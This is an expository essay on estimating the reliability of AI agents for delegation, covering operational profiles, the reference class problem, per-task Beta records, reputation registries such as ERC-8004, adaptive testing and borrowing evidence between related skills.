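Software engineers dealt with changing task mixes long before language-model agents existed. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, described an operational profile as a quantitative characterisation of how a system will be used. Training slides by Musa (1999) define it as the complete set of a system's functions with their probabilities of occurrence. In the slides' example of a telephone system, 18 per cent of operations are answered voice calls with no pager involved, 17 per cent are similar calls that go unanswered, and 15 per cent are fax calls. Engineers choose test cases in the same proportions, so that the success rate in testing estimates the success rate in use.

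On this view, a single score is an acceptable measure of reliability if it is reported with the profile that produced it. An orchestrator can therefore reasonably score agents on its own steady workload. Copying a score from a public benchmark or another company is harder to justify, because the profile behind that score is probably different and often unknown.

If the record keeps the task labels, the orchestrator can recalculate the score for a new profile. In *Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty*, Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo (2020) divide a program's possible inputs into groups, give each group its own Beta distribution for the probability of failure, and add these probabilities up, weighted by how often each group occurs. The same method works for success. A's 500 outcomes would typically include 380 successes in 400 edits and 40 in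 100 payments. Reweighting them for a job with 20 per cent edits gives an estimate of 0.51, with a 95% interval of about 0.44 to 0.59. This interval is centred near the right value for the new job, but it is more than twice as wide as the original because the record contains only 100 payments and the new job consists mostly of payments.

The orchestrator may not know the new profile exactly. Pietrantuono and colleagues represent this uncertainty with a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to the shares of several groups. Suppose the orchestrator initially treated every mix as equally likely and has seen only ten tasks from the new job, two edits and eight payments. Its estimate of A's success rate is 0.54, with an interval of roughly 0.39 to 0.69. About three-quarters of the remaining variance comes from not knowing the mix, so the orchestrator would learn more by watching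 which tasks arrive than by testing A further.

Researchers disagree about how much errors in the profile affect reliability estimates. According to Pietrantuono and colleagues, Musa found that in 99.4 per cent of the configurations he studied, the error in the reliability estimate was less than a fifth of the error in the profile. Two later groups also found little effect, but two others found a clear one. *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors* reports that errors in the estimates of four reliability models grew nonlinearly with errors in the profile. Pietrantuono and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in the models and programs studied.

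The weighted average suggests one way such differences arise. If ten per cent of the work shifts from edits to payments, A's success rate falls by 5.5 percentage points, but B's falls by 0.5, because B is almost equally good at both. Errors in the profile have little effect on the estimated reliability of a program whose functions all work nearly all the time. Language-model agents' success rates can vary much more between tasks, so Musa's result is unlikely to hold for all of them.

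Reweighting assumes, as Pietrantuono and colleagues state, that a new profile changes how often each group of tasks occurs but not what the tasks within a group are like. If A's old payments were all domestic and the new ones are in foreign currencies, its 40 per cent success rate on payments may no longer apply. The orchestrator could split payments by currency, but it could just as well split them by supplier, amount or invoice language.

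### The reference class problem

Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among such groupings the reference class problem. To estimate the probability of a single event, one has to treat it as a member of some class of similar events, and different classes give different answers. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of all the main interpretations of probability face this problem, including those that don't define probability as a frequency.

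Suppose A has succeeded on 40 of 100 payments and on 27 of 30 tasks with German instructions, none of which was a payment. Its next task is a payment with German instructions. The estimated probability of success is 0.40 based on the payments, 0.90 based on the German tasks, and 0.84 based on the whole record. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable data, but neither of these classes contains the other, and A's record includes no payments with German instructions. Most people would say that being a payment matters more than being in German, and they are probably right, but they would be relying on their knowledge of how agents fail, not on A's record.

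The problem undermines any claim that 0.84 is simply "A's reliability", because the class of all tasks in the record is only one of many possible classes. It also affects alternatives to the single score. An orchestrator that uses a separate rate for payments instead has still chosen a class, and someone could argue for a different one.

In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) offer a partial solution for anyone who makes many predictions. They call a set of predictions consistent with a class if the average prediction over that class is close to the average outcome. The single score of 0.84 is consistent with the class of all A's past tasks, but not with payments, where the average outcome is 0.40. If two prediction methods disagree substantially on a sizeable share of cases, those cases form a class of their own, and at least one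 of the methods must be inconsistent with the outcomes there. The orchestrator can find out which and correct it. Two methods therefore can't remain equally well supported while making very different predictions about a large share of cases.

This gives the orchestrator a practical test for a grouping. A split by kind of task is worth making if it changes the predictions and the outcomes support the change, and a split by day of the week probably isn't. But if one method predicts 0.8 and the other 0.7, the orchestrator needs roughly 80 outcomes from the disputed cases to distinguish the difference clearly from chance. Roth and Tolbert accept that their solution doesn't help with a single prediction, so an orchestrator with one German payment to assign must still judge which similarities matter.

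### How people and language models generalise from a record

Most people who use AI systems form an impression of what else a system can do from a few results, without calculating a score. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied these impressions with an online survey. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements, on questions from 79 tasks ranging from mathematics to law.

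In a pilot with randomly paired questions, participants usually left their estimates unchanged. This suggests that people don't keep one score for a model, because if they did, any correct answer would raise their expectations for every other question. They seem to consider whether two questions are related, and mostly decide that they aren't. Vafa and colleagues could also predict from the text of the questions which answers would change people's estimates, so these changes follow regular patterns.

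Users' assumptions about what a model can do may not match its abilities. Vafa and colleagues give the example of one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user correctly gives the first model only arithmetic problems, and it always succeeds. The user assumes the second model can do all three types of problem, and if they are equally common, it succeeds only two-thirds of the time. The second model therefore has a lower success rate in use, even though it can do everything the first can and more.

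Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible for any two models like these, provided neither is always right or always wrong. The proof shows only that some way of choosing tasks would cause the reversal, but their data suggest that people's actual choices sometimes would. When the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people would choose for them, because short interactions made people overconfident about the largest models. The 2024 study calculated these choices from a statistical model of people's beliefs and didn't have anyone delegate tasks. People also made each judgement after seeing a single answer, so the survey doesn't show how they would use a record of 500 answers.

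Language models that work with other agents have to make similar judgements. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) showed models their peers' answers from five earlier rounds, and then the peers' answers to a new question. In the simplest test, one of two peers had always been right and the other always wrong. The researchers then reversed these roles for the new question, which should have badly misled any model that relied on past performance. But one small model, after ordinary training, scored 86.5 per cent on mathematics problems without the reversal and 81.1 per cent with it. The drop was small, so the model was evidently judging the new answers mostly by how convincing they looked.

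Zhou and colleagues got models to use the history by splitting the work into two steps. The model first writes a profile of each peer from the history alone, then uses the profiles to answer the new question. In a test with one truthful peer and three that gave plausible wrong answers, Gemini 3 Flash answered 97.8 per cent of 90 questions correctly with this method and 84.4 per cent with no history.

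These tests didn't measure whether models can learn that a peer's reliability varies by task. In the tests with deceptive peers, each peer was either always right or always wrong. Another set of tests used four real models as peers. Their success no doubt varied by subject, but one was much stronger overall, and in the main version of the method the model was asked to name that one. The model also doesn't see the new question during the first step, so it has to judge its peers before it knows the subject. When the researchers swapped the reliable and unreliable peers under the two-step method, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy dropped by more than 40 per cent. A peer that is usually right but weak on the subject of the new question could mislead a model in the same way.

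Chu and Huang included partners whose reliability varied by task. In one scenario, a partner does a job in domain X, then one in domain Y, then another in X. In each domain, independently, the partner has a 0.7 chance of being good, with a 90 per cent success rate, and is otherwise weak, with a 30 per cent success rate. A success on the first X job raises the chance that the partner is good in X to 0.875. A software change then lowers it to 0.725, so the last job has a 0.735 chance of success. Failure on that job costs 12, so delegating it has an expected cost of 3.18, less than the 3.5 for a guaranteed backup.

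The result of the Y job makes no difference to this calculation. But if the partner failed on Y, an orchestrator that kept a single score for X and Y and ignored the software change would count one success and one failure, and lower its estimate of the partner's chance of success to 0.6. Delegating would then appear to cost 4.8, and the orchestrator would buy a backup it didn't need.

Chu and Huang tested seven models with five pairs of histories in which the evidence differed but the best choice stayed the same, including a pair based on this scenario. Five of the models chose correctly in all five pairs, and the other two in four. However, Chu and Huang had given the models all the probabilities and told them that the partner's performance in X was independent of its performance in Y. The models showed that they could apply this information, but they didn't have to work out from a record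 of successes and failures that the partner was better at some tasks than others.

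## Keeping a separate record for each kind of task

The most direct alternative to a single score is a separate Beta estimate for each combination of agent and context, called a cell. When a task arrives, the orchestrator labels it with its kind and any other conditions it tracks, such as the tools. It then looks up each candidate agent's estimate for that context and either delegates the task to the agent with the best estimate or keeps the task itself. Once somebody has checked the result, the orchestrator adds the outcome only to the cell for that agent and context.

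Agent A's record contains 400 edits and 100 payments but no translations. Starting from a uniform prior, the estimates are:

| Cell | Posterior | Mean | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, edits | Beta(381, 21) | 0.95 | 0.92 to 0.97 |
| A, payments | Beta(41, 61) | 0.40 | 0.31 to 0.50 |
| A, translations | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.025 to 0.975 |

With a threshold of 0.8 for delegating, as before, the orchestrator gives A the edits and withholds the payments.

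Separate records quickly show when an agent is unreliable at one kind of task. If A succeeds on only two of five payments, the probability that its reliability on payments exceeds 0.8 is below 2 per cent. Confirming that an agent is reliable takes longer, because the orchestrator needs 13 successes without a failure on one kind of task to be 95 per cent sure that A's reliability on it exceeds 0.8.

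### The evidence that 240 cells need

Prompt wording, tools and model version can all affect success, so the orchestrator might track them as well as the kind of task. With ten kinds of task, four sets of tools, three prompt templates and two model versions, each agent's record would have 10 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 240 cells, one for each combination. Five hundred outcomes would average about two per cell. If each outcome were equally likely to fall in any cell, about 30 cells would be empty and about 157 would hold two outcomes or fewer.

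As with agent B, two successes from a uniform prior give a mean of 0.75, which is below the threshold of 0.8. An orchestrator that strictly followed the estimates would therefore not delegate in a cell where the agent had never failed. It would collect no more outcomes there, so the estimate would never change. An empty cell starts at 0.50 and would never receive a task. To get started, the orchestrator needs either deliberate tests or a more optimistic prior.

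A stricter standard requires far more evidence. After n successes and no failures the posterior is Beta(n + 1, 1), and the probability that reliability exceeds r is

P(θ > r) = 1 − rⁿ⁺¹.

For r = 0.95, this probability first reaches 95 per cent at n = 58. Meeting that standard in all 240 cells takes at least 240 × 58 = 13,920 attempts. A single failure raises the requirement for its cell to 92 attempts, and an agent whose true reliability is 0.97 has only a 17 per cent chance of completing 58 attempts without failing.

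The cost depends heavily on the task. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that single tasks in some agent benchmarks use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens, the units of text for which providers charge. At $100 a run, 13,920 runs would cost about $1.4 million per agent. Many tasks are far cheaper, but even at $1 a run the total would be nearly $14,000, and each further model version would add 120 empty cells. Outcomes from ordinary work only need to be checked, but the orchestrator can't choose which cells they fall into.

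Real tasks are rarely spread evenly across the cells, so some cells collect outcomes faster. If 20 of the cells received 80 per cent of the tasks, they would hold about 20 outcomes each. The orchestrator can also hold some conditions constant instead of recording them. If it always supplies the same tools and the same template, and the provider lets it stay on one model version, only ten cells remain, with about 50 outcomes in each. A cell with 45 successes in 50 has a mean of 0.88 and an interval of 0.79 to 0.96. The orchestrator may not need to know how the agent would perform with other tools or wording, which these records would not show.

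### Choosing the labels

The orchestrator has to label a task before delegating it, because that is when it uses the estimate. Anyone who can change the label afterwards can distort the record. Suppose A's provider reclassifies failed payments as "disputed payments". A's success rate on ordinary payments will rise, and the orchestrator will apply that inflated rate to new payments, which still arrive with the ordinary label. It is therefore safer for the orchestrator to assign the labels than the agent or its provider.

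An honest labeller also makes mistakes, and these do most damage to the rarer kinds of task. Suppose a classifier mislabels 10 per cent of A's edits as payments and 10 per cent of its payments as edits. The payments cell then contains 90 real payments and 40 edits, with an expected success rate of

(90 × 0.40 + 40 × 0.95) / 130 = 0.57.

The same error rate lowers the estimate for edits only from 0.95 to 0.94. The 0.57 estimate is still a fair forecast for tasks this classifier labels as payments, as long as the mix of work stays the same. It is much too high for an orchestrator that takes over the record and identifies payments correctly.

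Broad labels hide variation within a cell, and narrow ones leave too few outcomes to measure it. The trade-off is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a cell contains n outcomes, half from each of two subkinds, and the average success rate is p. Splitting the cell reduces the average squared error of the estimated rates only if the two true rates differ by more than

2 √( p(1 − p) / (n + 1) ).

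If p = 0.8, the difference has to exceed about 17 percentage points with 20 outcomes and about 6 points with 200. Splitting domestic from foreign payments might therefore be a mistake in the agent's first month but worthwhile a year later.

An orchestrator can postpone this choice by storing the full description of each task, including its tools and wording, and grouping the outcomes later. But if it searches the record for a good split, it may find one that looks useful only by chance. If it tries 20 irrelevant splits with a test that wrongly accepts each one 5 per cent of the time, the probability of accepting at least one is about 64 per cent. The orchestrator should therefore test a promising split on new outcomes.

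Pilditch recommends grouping by every factor the evaluator varies that may affect performance, for example by model, task and difficulty together, but acknowledges that finer groups need more observations. This is reasonable advice for an evaluator who can do as many runs as the design requires, but it is much harder to follow with 500 outcomes from ordinary work.

Some tasks will fit no label. If they all go in an "other" cell, their average may combine a legal translation with a database repair and be a poor guide to either. The orchestrator can instead use a broader category, give the task to a person, or delegate it and check the result with extra care. Tasks that fit two labels are a little easier to handle. If a job requires A to edit a file and then make a payment, and the two steps fail independently, its chance of success is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38.

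### Proposals for context-specific records

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a marketplace for software work in which each agent has a separate "reputation card" for each kind of task, such as debugging or security auditing. Every check on an agent's work adds an entry with the task, the method of verification and its strength, the outcome, the time, and any later dispute or penalty. A card combines only the entries for its own kind of work and gives more weight to recent and strongly verified ones. The marketplace uses the relevant card to rank agents, to decide what data and tools they may access, and to set the collateral they forfeit if they perform badly.

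In the paper's example, agent α has succeeded at 92 per cent of 500 debugging tasks, verified by automated tests. Agent β has succeeded at 88 per cent of 50 debugging tasks and at 85 per cent of 30 security audits, which experts reviewed by hand. The next job is a security audit of a program that handles $10 million. If each agent has a single overall score, α ranks higher, with 0.92 to β's 0.87 or so. Separate records favour β for this job, because debugging results don't count towards the security record.

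The comparison is less clear when α also has ten security audits that only automated scanners have checked. Chishti and colleagues don't specify how many of these succeeded. If all ten did, α's security card would have a Beta mean of 0.92 and β's about 0.83, so α would be ahead again on counts alone. Whether β ranks higher depends on how much more an expert review counts than a scan. The framework doesn't specify this. It only ranks static analysis (inspecting code without running it) below automated tests, and automated tests below expert review. The paper lists how to measure strength as an open problem.

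*AgentReputation* is a design with no implementation or experiments. It leaves open how finely to describe tasks and checks, and how newcomers should earn their first outcomes, though it suggests asking them for more collateral, restricting them to low-risk tasks or having them complete demonstration tasks. It also assumes that debugging success is no evidence about security work. If the two skills are related, ignoring 500 debugging outcomes discards useful evidence.

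*Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also notes that an agent's reliability varies with its prompts, tools and context. It proposes a "context-aware" reputation profile, which combines the agent's completion rate, timeliness, contribution of resources and consistency of records into a weighted score. Bayesian updating adds new evidence, and older evidence gradually loses weight. The profile covers four aspects of performance, but the paper doesn't describe a separate record for each kind of task.

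Hu and colleagues built other parts of their system and tested them in two experiments, but neither tested whether the reputation profile predicts success. In the first, with agents running on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, their detector of malicious behaviour outperformed two existing methods by an average of 15.0 and 16.6 per cent. The second measured how long the system took to commit a batch of records to a blockchain, a ledger that several parties maintain jointly, and 99 per cent of requests took less than a third of a second.

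*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes agents that carry signed credentials for specific capabilities, such as translating legal documents. An orchestrator could use such a credential instead of running its own tests to build a record for that kind of task, provided that the issuer tested the agent under similar conditions.

### Task labels in the ERC-8004 registry

ERC-8004, a proposed standard already in public use, defines registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains where agents can register and their clients can post feedback. The first draft (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) let clients optionally attach a skill, a task and a context to each rating. The skill labels came from a protocol in which agents advertise their own skills, so two agents could use different labels for the same work. A later draft (Ethereum, *ERC-8004*) required a score from 0 to 100 and provided two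 optional tags.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the registries on three blockchains from their launch in early 2026 to 13 May. In the deployed version, each feedback record has a score and two free-form tags that name what the score measures, such as uptime or success rate. Clients can name the tool, task or skill only in a separate file, where these details are optional. So a user of the registry may know that a client scored an agent's success rate without knowing what the agent was trying to do. One early record, shown in Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026), gives an agent a score of 100 and the tags "composable" and "efficient" but names no task.

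Few clients fill in the optional details. *AgentValve* (2026), which summarises the study's results, reports that more than 98 per cent of the feedback records contain neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. That leaves at most about 3,000 of just over 150,000 records with either, while more than 170,000 agents were registered. For nearly all agents, therefore, this feedback cannot be sorted into cells by kind of task.

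Much of the feedback may not be genuine. Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5 per cent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 per cent on Base as likely participants in coordinated campaigns, in which one party can pose as many reviewers. Removing their feedback would leave 15.8, 77.9 and 86.8 per cent of the rated agents, respectively, with no feedback. Splitting records by task would make such manipulation easier, because a few false reports can outweigh two genuine outcomes in a task's record but would hardly change a record of 500.

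### Deciding which cells to test

An orchestrator that can run some tests shouldn't run the same number in every cell, because some cells already have clear results. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, provide a rule for choosing the next test. They give each prompt in a benchmark its own Beta distribution and estimate how many prompts have a success probability above a threshold ν. If γ is the current probability that a prompt falls below ν, the prompt contributes γ(1 − γ) to the variance of that number. The rule is to choose the prompt for which one more run is expected to reduce the variance the most.

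The same calculation works for cells if each test is a fresh task from the cell. With a threshold of 0.8 and uniform priors, four possible records give:

| Record in the cell | Probability that reliability is below 0.8 | Expected reduction in variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No outcomes | 0.80 | 0.026 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.41 | 0.027 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.09 | 0.003 |
| 40 of 100 | 1.00 | 0.000 |

The next test should go to the cell with three successes, which ranks slightly above the empty one. Another test in the last cell would be useless, since one more outcome can't plausibly bring it near the threshold. The rule treats all cells as equally important, so an orchestrator would also want to give more weight to cells with more work or higher stakes.

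Kher and colleagues compared the rule with testing every prompt equally often. The rule needed 43 to 44 per cent fewer runs on two agent benchmarks (27 GAIA questions and 15 household tasks in a text simulation called ALFWorld). It had no significant advantage on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests that a model should refuse, when the threshold was a refusal rate of 0.95. The model refused most of the requests almost every time, but confirming that a rate exceeds 0.95 takes many runs, so the rule kept retesting most of the prompts. At thresholds of 0.8 and below, it needed 54 to 84 per cent fewer runs. Adaptive testing may therefore save few runs for an orchestrator with a high threshold and mostly good cells.

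The GAIA results also show that one run per task can be misleading. A single run suggested that the agent could answer 17 of the 27 questions. After repeated runs, the estimated average success rate was 54 per cent, and the most probable number of questions with a success rate above 90 per cent was only six.

### Deciding when to stop

Pilditch's program, optstop, stops testing an item or group of items once the interval for its success rate is narrower than a chosen width. It can also stop when further results barely narrow the interval. When the estimated success rate is below 1 per cent, the program multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the chosen width, which gives rare successes more chance to appear. The method assumes that outcomes within each group are exchangeable and that the items come in random order.

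To test optstop, Pilditch ran nine evaluations in full, most with ten runs of each of 200 items, and calculated where the program would have ended each one. It would have stopped once the 97% interval was less than five percentage points wide or had stabilised. This would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs, and between 59% and 84% in the three evaluations with success-or-failure outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortened evaluations' scores differed from those of the full evaluations by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most.

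None of the nine evaluations involved agents using tools, and the reduction in runs is relative to a generous plan of about 2,000. If outcomes are independent, a 97 per cent interval five points wide takes about 360 outcomes at a success rate of 95 per cent and about 1,900 at 50 per cent. An orchestrator with two outcomes per cell has no excess runs to cut. The intervals may also be too narrow. In a simulation where success rates varied moderately between items, intervals that should have contained the true value 94 per cent of the time did so only about 80 per cent.

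Deciding whether to delegate seldom requires an estimate that precise. The orchestrator can stop testing once it is confident that a cell's success rate is above or below the threshold, and for A's payments five outcomes were enough. Cells with success rates close to the threshold need many tests, but a wrong decision about them also does the least harm per task.

### Comparing two agents on fewer tasks

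If the task must go to one of two agents, the orchestrator only needs to know which is better. Kher and colleagues adapted their rule to this case by running both systems on the prompt expected to give the largest combined reduction in variance. In a simulation with a budget of one run per system for every two prompts, the adapted rule identified the better system 84 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent when the runs were spread evenly.

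In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) went through the recorded outcomes of finished benchmarks in many random orders and checked whether a decision rule applied to only some of them gave the same verdict as the full results. The rule could also leave a comparison undecided. It could give a verdict only once the outcomes included tasks from every group, such as every software repository, roughly in proportion to the group's size.

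Huang considered a share of the tasks sufficient if it met three conditions. The rule could contradict the full results in at most 5 per cent of cases in either direction, give a verdict before covering the groups in at most 5 per cent, and leave at most 25 per cent undecided. Huang and Shen (2026), in *ParEvalLayer*, applied the same method to largely the same data and added OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. When the question was simply which agent had the higher success rate, the results were:

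| Benchmark | Typical number of shared tasks | Share needed | Approximate number needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AppWorld | 585 | 15% | 88 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 359 | 20% | 72 |
| τ-bench | 278 | 25% | 70 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 496 | 90% | 447 |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | more than 95% | more than 285 |

On the two software benchmarks, undecided comparisons were a bigger problem than wrong verdicts. With a quarter of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, the rule met the targets for errors and coverage but left 94 per cent of comparisons undecided. Testing for a larger lead sometimes required fewer tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, deciding whether one agent led by more than five percentage points took 55 per cent of the tasks, and a lead of more than ten took 35 per cent.

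Finer groups made comparisons harder to decide. When Huang grouped the SWE-bench Lite tasks by difficulty as well as repository, most comparisons remained undecided even after three-quarters of the tasks. Requiring only one task from each repository brought the undecided share below 25 per cent at the same point.

Testing agents on the cheapest tasks first saved money but made comparisons unreliable. On τ-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks made up only 11.5 per cent of the cost, but never covered the three service areas (airline, retail and telecom) in the required proportions. In four of the five comparisons where one agent was actually ahead by more than five points, the cheap tasks led to the wrong conclusion. These results come from only four agents, so they show that cheap-first testing can fail but not how often it does.

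These shares describe completed benchmarks, and Huang and Shen caution that an evaluator who repeatedly checks a live test needs a stopping rule designed for that. The shares also apply to a single overall comparison between two agents. But an orchestrator choosing an agent for payments has to compare the two on payment tasks, and 88 tasks spread evenly over ten kinds would include only about nine of those.

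## Borrowing evidence between related skills

If an orchestrator keeps separate records, many cells will be nearly empty, and it will have no direct evidence when an agent has never attempted a kind of task. A record on a related skill could help. An agent that pays invoices reliably can probably issue refunds too, even if nobody has asked it to. Borrowing means using outcomes from one cell to help estimate reliability in another. The orchestrator has to decide which skills are related and how much an outcome on one should count towards the other.

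### Similarity between tasks

Researchers studying trust in online commerce faced the same problem. *Trust Evaluation Using an Improved Context Similarity Measurement* (Raeesi, Morid and Shajari, 2014) describes a simple solution, which is to multiply the trust an agent has earned in a known context by the similarity between that context and the new one. Similarity is a number from 0 to 1, and one way to calculate it is to compare keywords. If uploading a PDF file has the keywords "write", "pdf" and "file", and uploading a DOC file has "write", "doc" and "file", the two tasks share two of four distinct keywords, so their similarity is 0.5. An agent with a success rate of 0.9 on PDF files would then get 0.45 for DOC files.

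Multiplying in this way treats missing evidence as evidence of failure. If two tasks have nothing in common, the agent's estimated reliability on the new one is zero, although the orchestrator has no reason to expect the agent to fail. The rule Cerutti and colleagues proposed for their sensor avoids this mistake by leaving the orchestrator uncertain when a record doesn't apply.

The similarity number is also somewhat arbitrary. Many methods arrange contexts in a tree of categories and measure the distance between two contexts. For one pair of services in an example tree, one published formula gives a similarity of 1/3 and another gives 3/5. Such trees are often more detailed in some branches than in others, which distorts the distances. Raeesi and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each link according to how often a search engine found the two terms on the same pages. They report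 that this improved trust estimates on data from Epinions.com, a product review site. But two terms can often appear together even if skill at one task is weak evidence of skill at the other.

*Clarifying Trust in Social Internet of Things* (Lin and Dong, 2017) breaks tasks into characteristics. It estimates trust for each characteristic from earlier tasks that shared it, then averages these estimates, weighted by each characteristic's importance in the new task. For example, Alice wants live traffic information from Bob's smartphone, which has never supplied it but has supplied GPS and image data. She can estimate her trust in the phone for this task from its record on those earlier ones.

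Suppose Bob's phone scores 0.9 on a task that needs only GPS, and 0.7 on one that depends 40 per cent on GPS and 60 per cent on images. The estimate for GPS is (1 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7) / 1.4 = 0.84, and the estimate for images is 0.7. If live traffic depends equally on both, the phone's estimated score is 0.77. But if the traffic report is useless unless both parts work, and they fail independently, the chance of success is only 0.84 × 0.7 = 0.59. The formula also ignores how many attempts each score is based on, so a score from one attempt counts as much as a score from a hundred.

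Even tasks that look the same can have different success rates. In *Same Tasks, Different Apps*, Tran, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave agents Android tasks, such as setting an alarm for 6 p.m., and changed only the app, keeping the goal, starting state and condition for success the same. Eleven agents that worked from the instruction alone completed 38.7 per cent of tasks on apps from an established benchmark and 27.3 per cent on new apps with the same functions.

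The drop varied widely between apps. An agent's success rates on the new apps typically had a standard deviation of 20 to 37 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 29.0 points on the tasks taken from the established benchmark. Some developers may have tuned their agents to the original apps, which would exaggerate the average drop but wouldn't explain the large differences among the new apps. A measure of similarity based on the user's goal would have rated all these apps as identical, so it is safer to use outcomes to learn how well success on one skill predicts success on another.

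### A weighted average of outcomes

Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, propose an estimator that applies the weights to outcomes. Let n(i, j) be the number of attempts agent i has made at skill j, and o(i, j) the share that succeeded. The estimate for skill k is

R(i, k) = Σⱼ W(k, j) n(i, j) o(i, j) / Σⱼ W(k, j) n(i, j).

The coupling W(k, j) determines how much an outcome on skill j counts towards skill k. It is 1 when j and k are the same skill, and usually between 0 and 1 otherwise.

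Suppose agent D has succeeded at one of two refunds and 18 of 20 payments. With a coupling of 0.1, each payment counts as a tenth of a refund, so the 20 payments add two outcomes' worth of evidence:

(1 + 0.1 × 18) / (2 + 0.1 × 20) = 2.8 / 4 = 0.70.

If the coupling is 0, the payments don't affect the estimate, which is 0.50, as with separate records. If it is 1, every outcome counts equally and the estimate is 19/22, or 0.86, the same as the single score. The estimator adds no imaginary successes or failures, so these numbers differ slightly from Beta estimates.

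Borrowing makes the estimate less sensitive to luck (lower variance) but pulls it towards the success rate on the other skill (higher bias). The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) of each method when the agent has attempted 20 payments and its true success rate on payments is 0.9.

| True rate on refunds | Refunds attempted | Separate records | Coupling of 0.1 | Single score |
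| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

When the agent is equally good at both skills, pooling everything works best. When it is much worse at refunds and has attempted only two of them, a modest amount of borrowing gives the smallest error. Once it has attempted 20, borrowing makes almost no difference and pooling makes the estimate worse.

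A coupling of 0.1 sounds cautious, but its effect depends on the length of the related record. If D had made 2,000 payments with the same success rate, they would count as 200 refunds and raise its estimate to 0.90. The two real refunds would hardly matter. Even a perfect knowledge of D's success rate on payments can't reveal its exact rate on refunds. If the two rates typically differ by δ, and the refund rate is around p, the payments record is worth at most about

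p(1 − p) / δ²

refunds, however long it is. For p = 0.8 and δ = 0.15, that is seven. A fixed coupling ignores this limit.

Hierarchical models treat an agent's success rates on related skills as draws from a common distribution. The closer together the rates are, the more evidence the model borrows from one skill to estimate another. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a model of this kind that groups subdomains into domains and borrows only between subdomains of the same domain. It combines the results into an overall reliability using an operational profile.

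### When borrowing helps

Xia and Wang identify three quantities that determine whether borrowing is worthwhile:

- Heterogeneity, H, is the average difference between two agents' success rates. For each pair of agents, it takes the root mean square of the differences across skills.
- Evidence, N, is the average number of attempts per cell.
- Correlation, C, measures whether agents that do well on one skill also tend to do well on others. It is the average correlation between two skills' success rates across agents.

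Borrowing should do best when agents differ a lot, cells are sparse and skills are correlated. If agents hardly differ, a single score is good enough to choose between them, and if each cell holds plenty of outcomes, separate records are accurate without borrowing.

H is a crude measure of specialisation, because it is also high when one agent beats another by the same wide margin on every skill. It has to be read together with C, which is high when agents differ mostly in general ability.

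To test these expectations, Xia and Wang simulated 12 agents with four skills in two correlated groups, and ran 500 trials for each setting. They measured regret, the gap between the true success rates of the best agent for a skill and the agent chosen, averaged over skills. With H at 0.6 and one attempt per cell, borrowing reduced regret by about 40 per cent, from 0.176 with separate records to 0.107. Regret under the two methods converged as attempts accumulated.

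Increasing the coupling beyond 0.1 brought little further improvement, probably because borrowing mainly broke ties. Suppose every agent has made one pass-or-fail attempt at the target skill and one at a related skill. An agent that passed both gets an estimate of 1. With a coupling of w, an agent that passed only the target skill gets 1/(1 + w), and one that passed only the related skill gets w/(1 + w). The ranking is the same for any w between 0 and 1, so the orchestrator picks the same agent. An orchestrator with separate records for each skill could probably get much of the benefit by using the related skill to choose between agents with equal scores.

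When skills were uncorrelated, borrowing with a fixed coupling increased regret by 0.018 compared with keeping separate records. Xia and Wang therefore also tested an adaptive coupling, set to 0.1 times the measured correlation between two skills, or zero if that correlation is negative. It was never worse than separate records in the simulation. With only 12 agents, unrelated skills will often appear somewhat correlated by chance, but the resulting coupling would average only about 0.01, too small to do much damage.

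### How strongly skills are correlated

Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a public leaderboard captured in July 2026. Among the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, the rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks averaged 0.79 and was positive for every pair. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes earlier studies that found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73.

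Another measure is the share of variation between models that a single underlying factor can explain. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. It used data from the same leaderboard as Zhu, so the two studies aren't independent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90 per cent for 19 models on five benchmarks, but it also found a correlation of only 0.04 between a test of writing code and a hard test of general knowledge. That correlation may be based on very few models.

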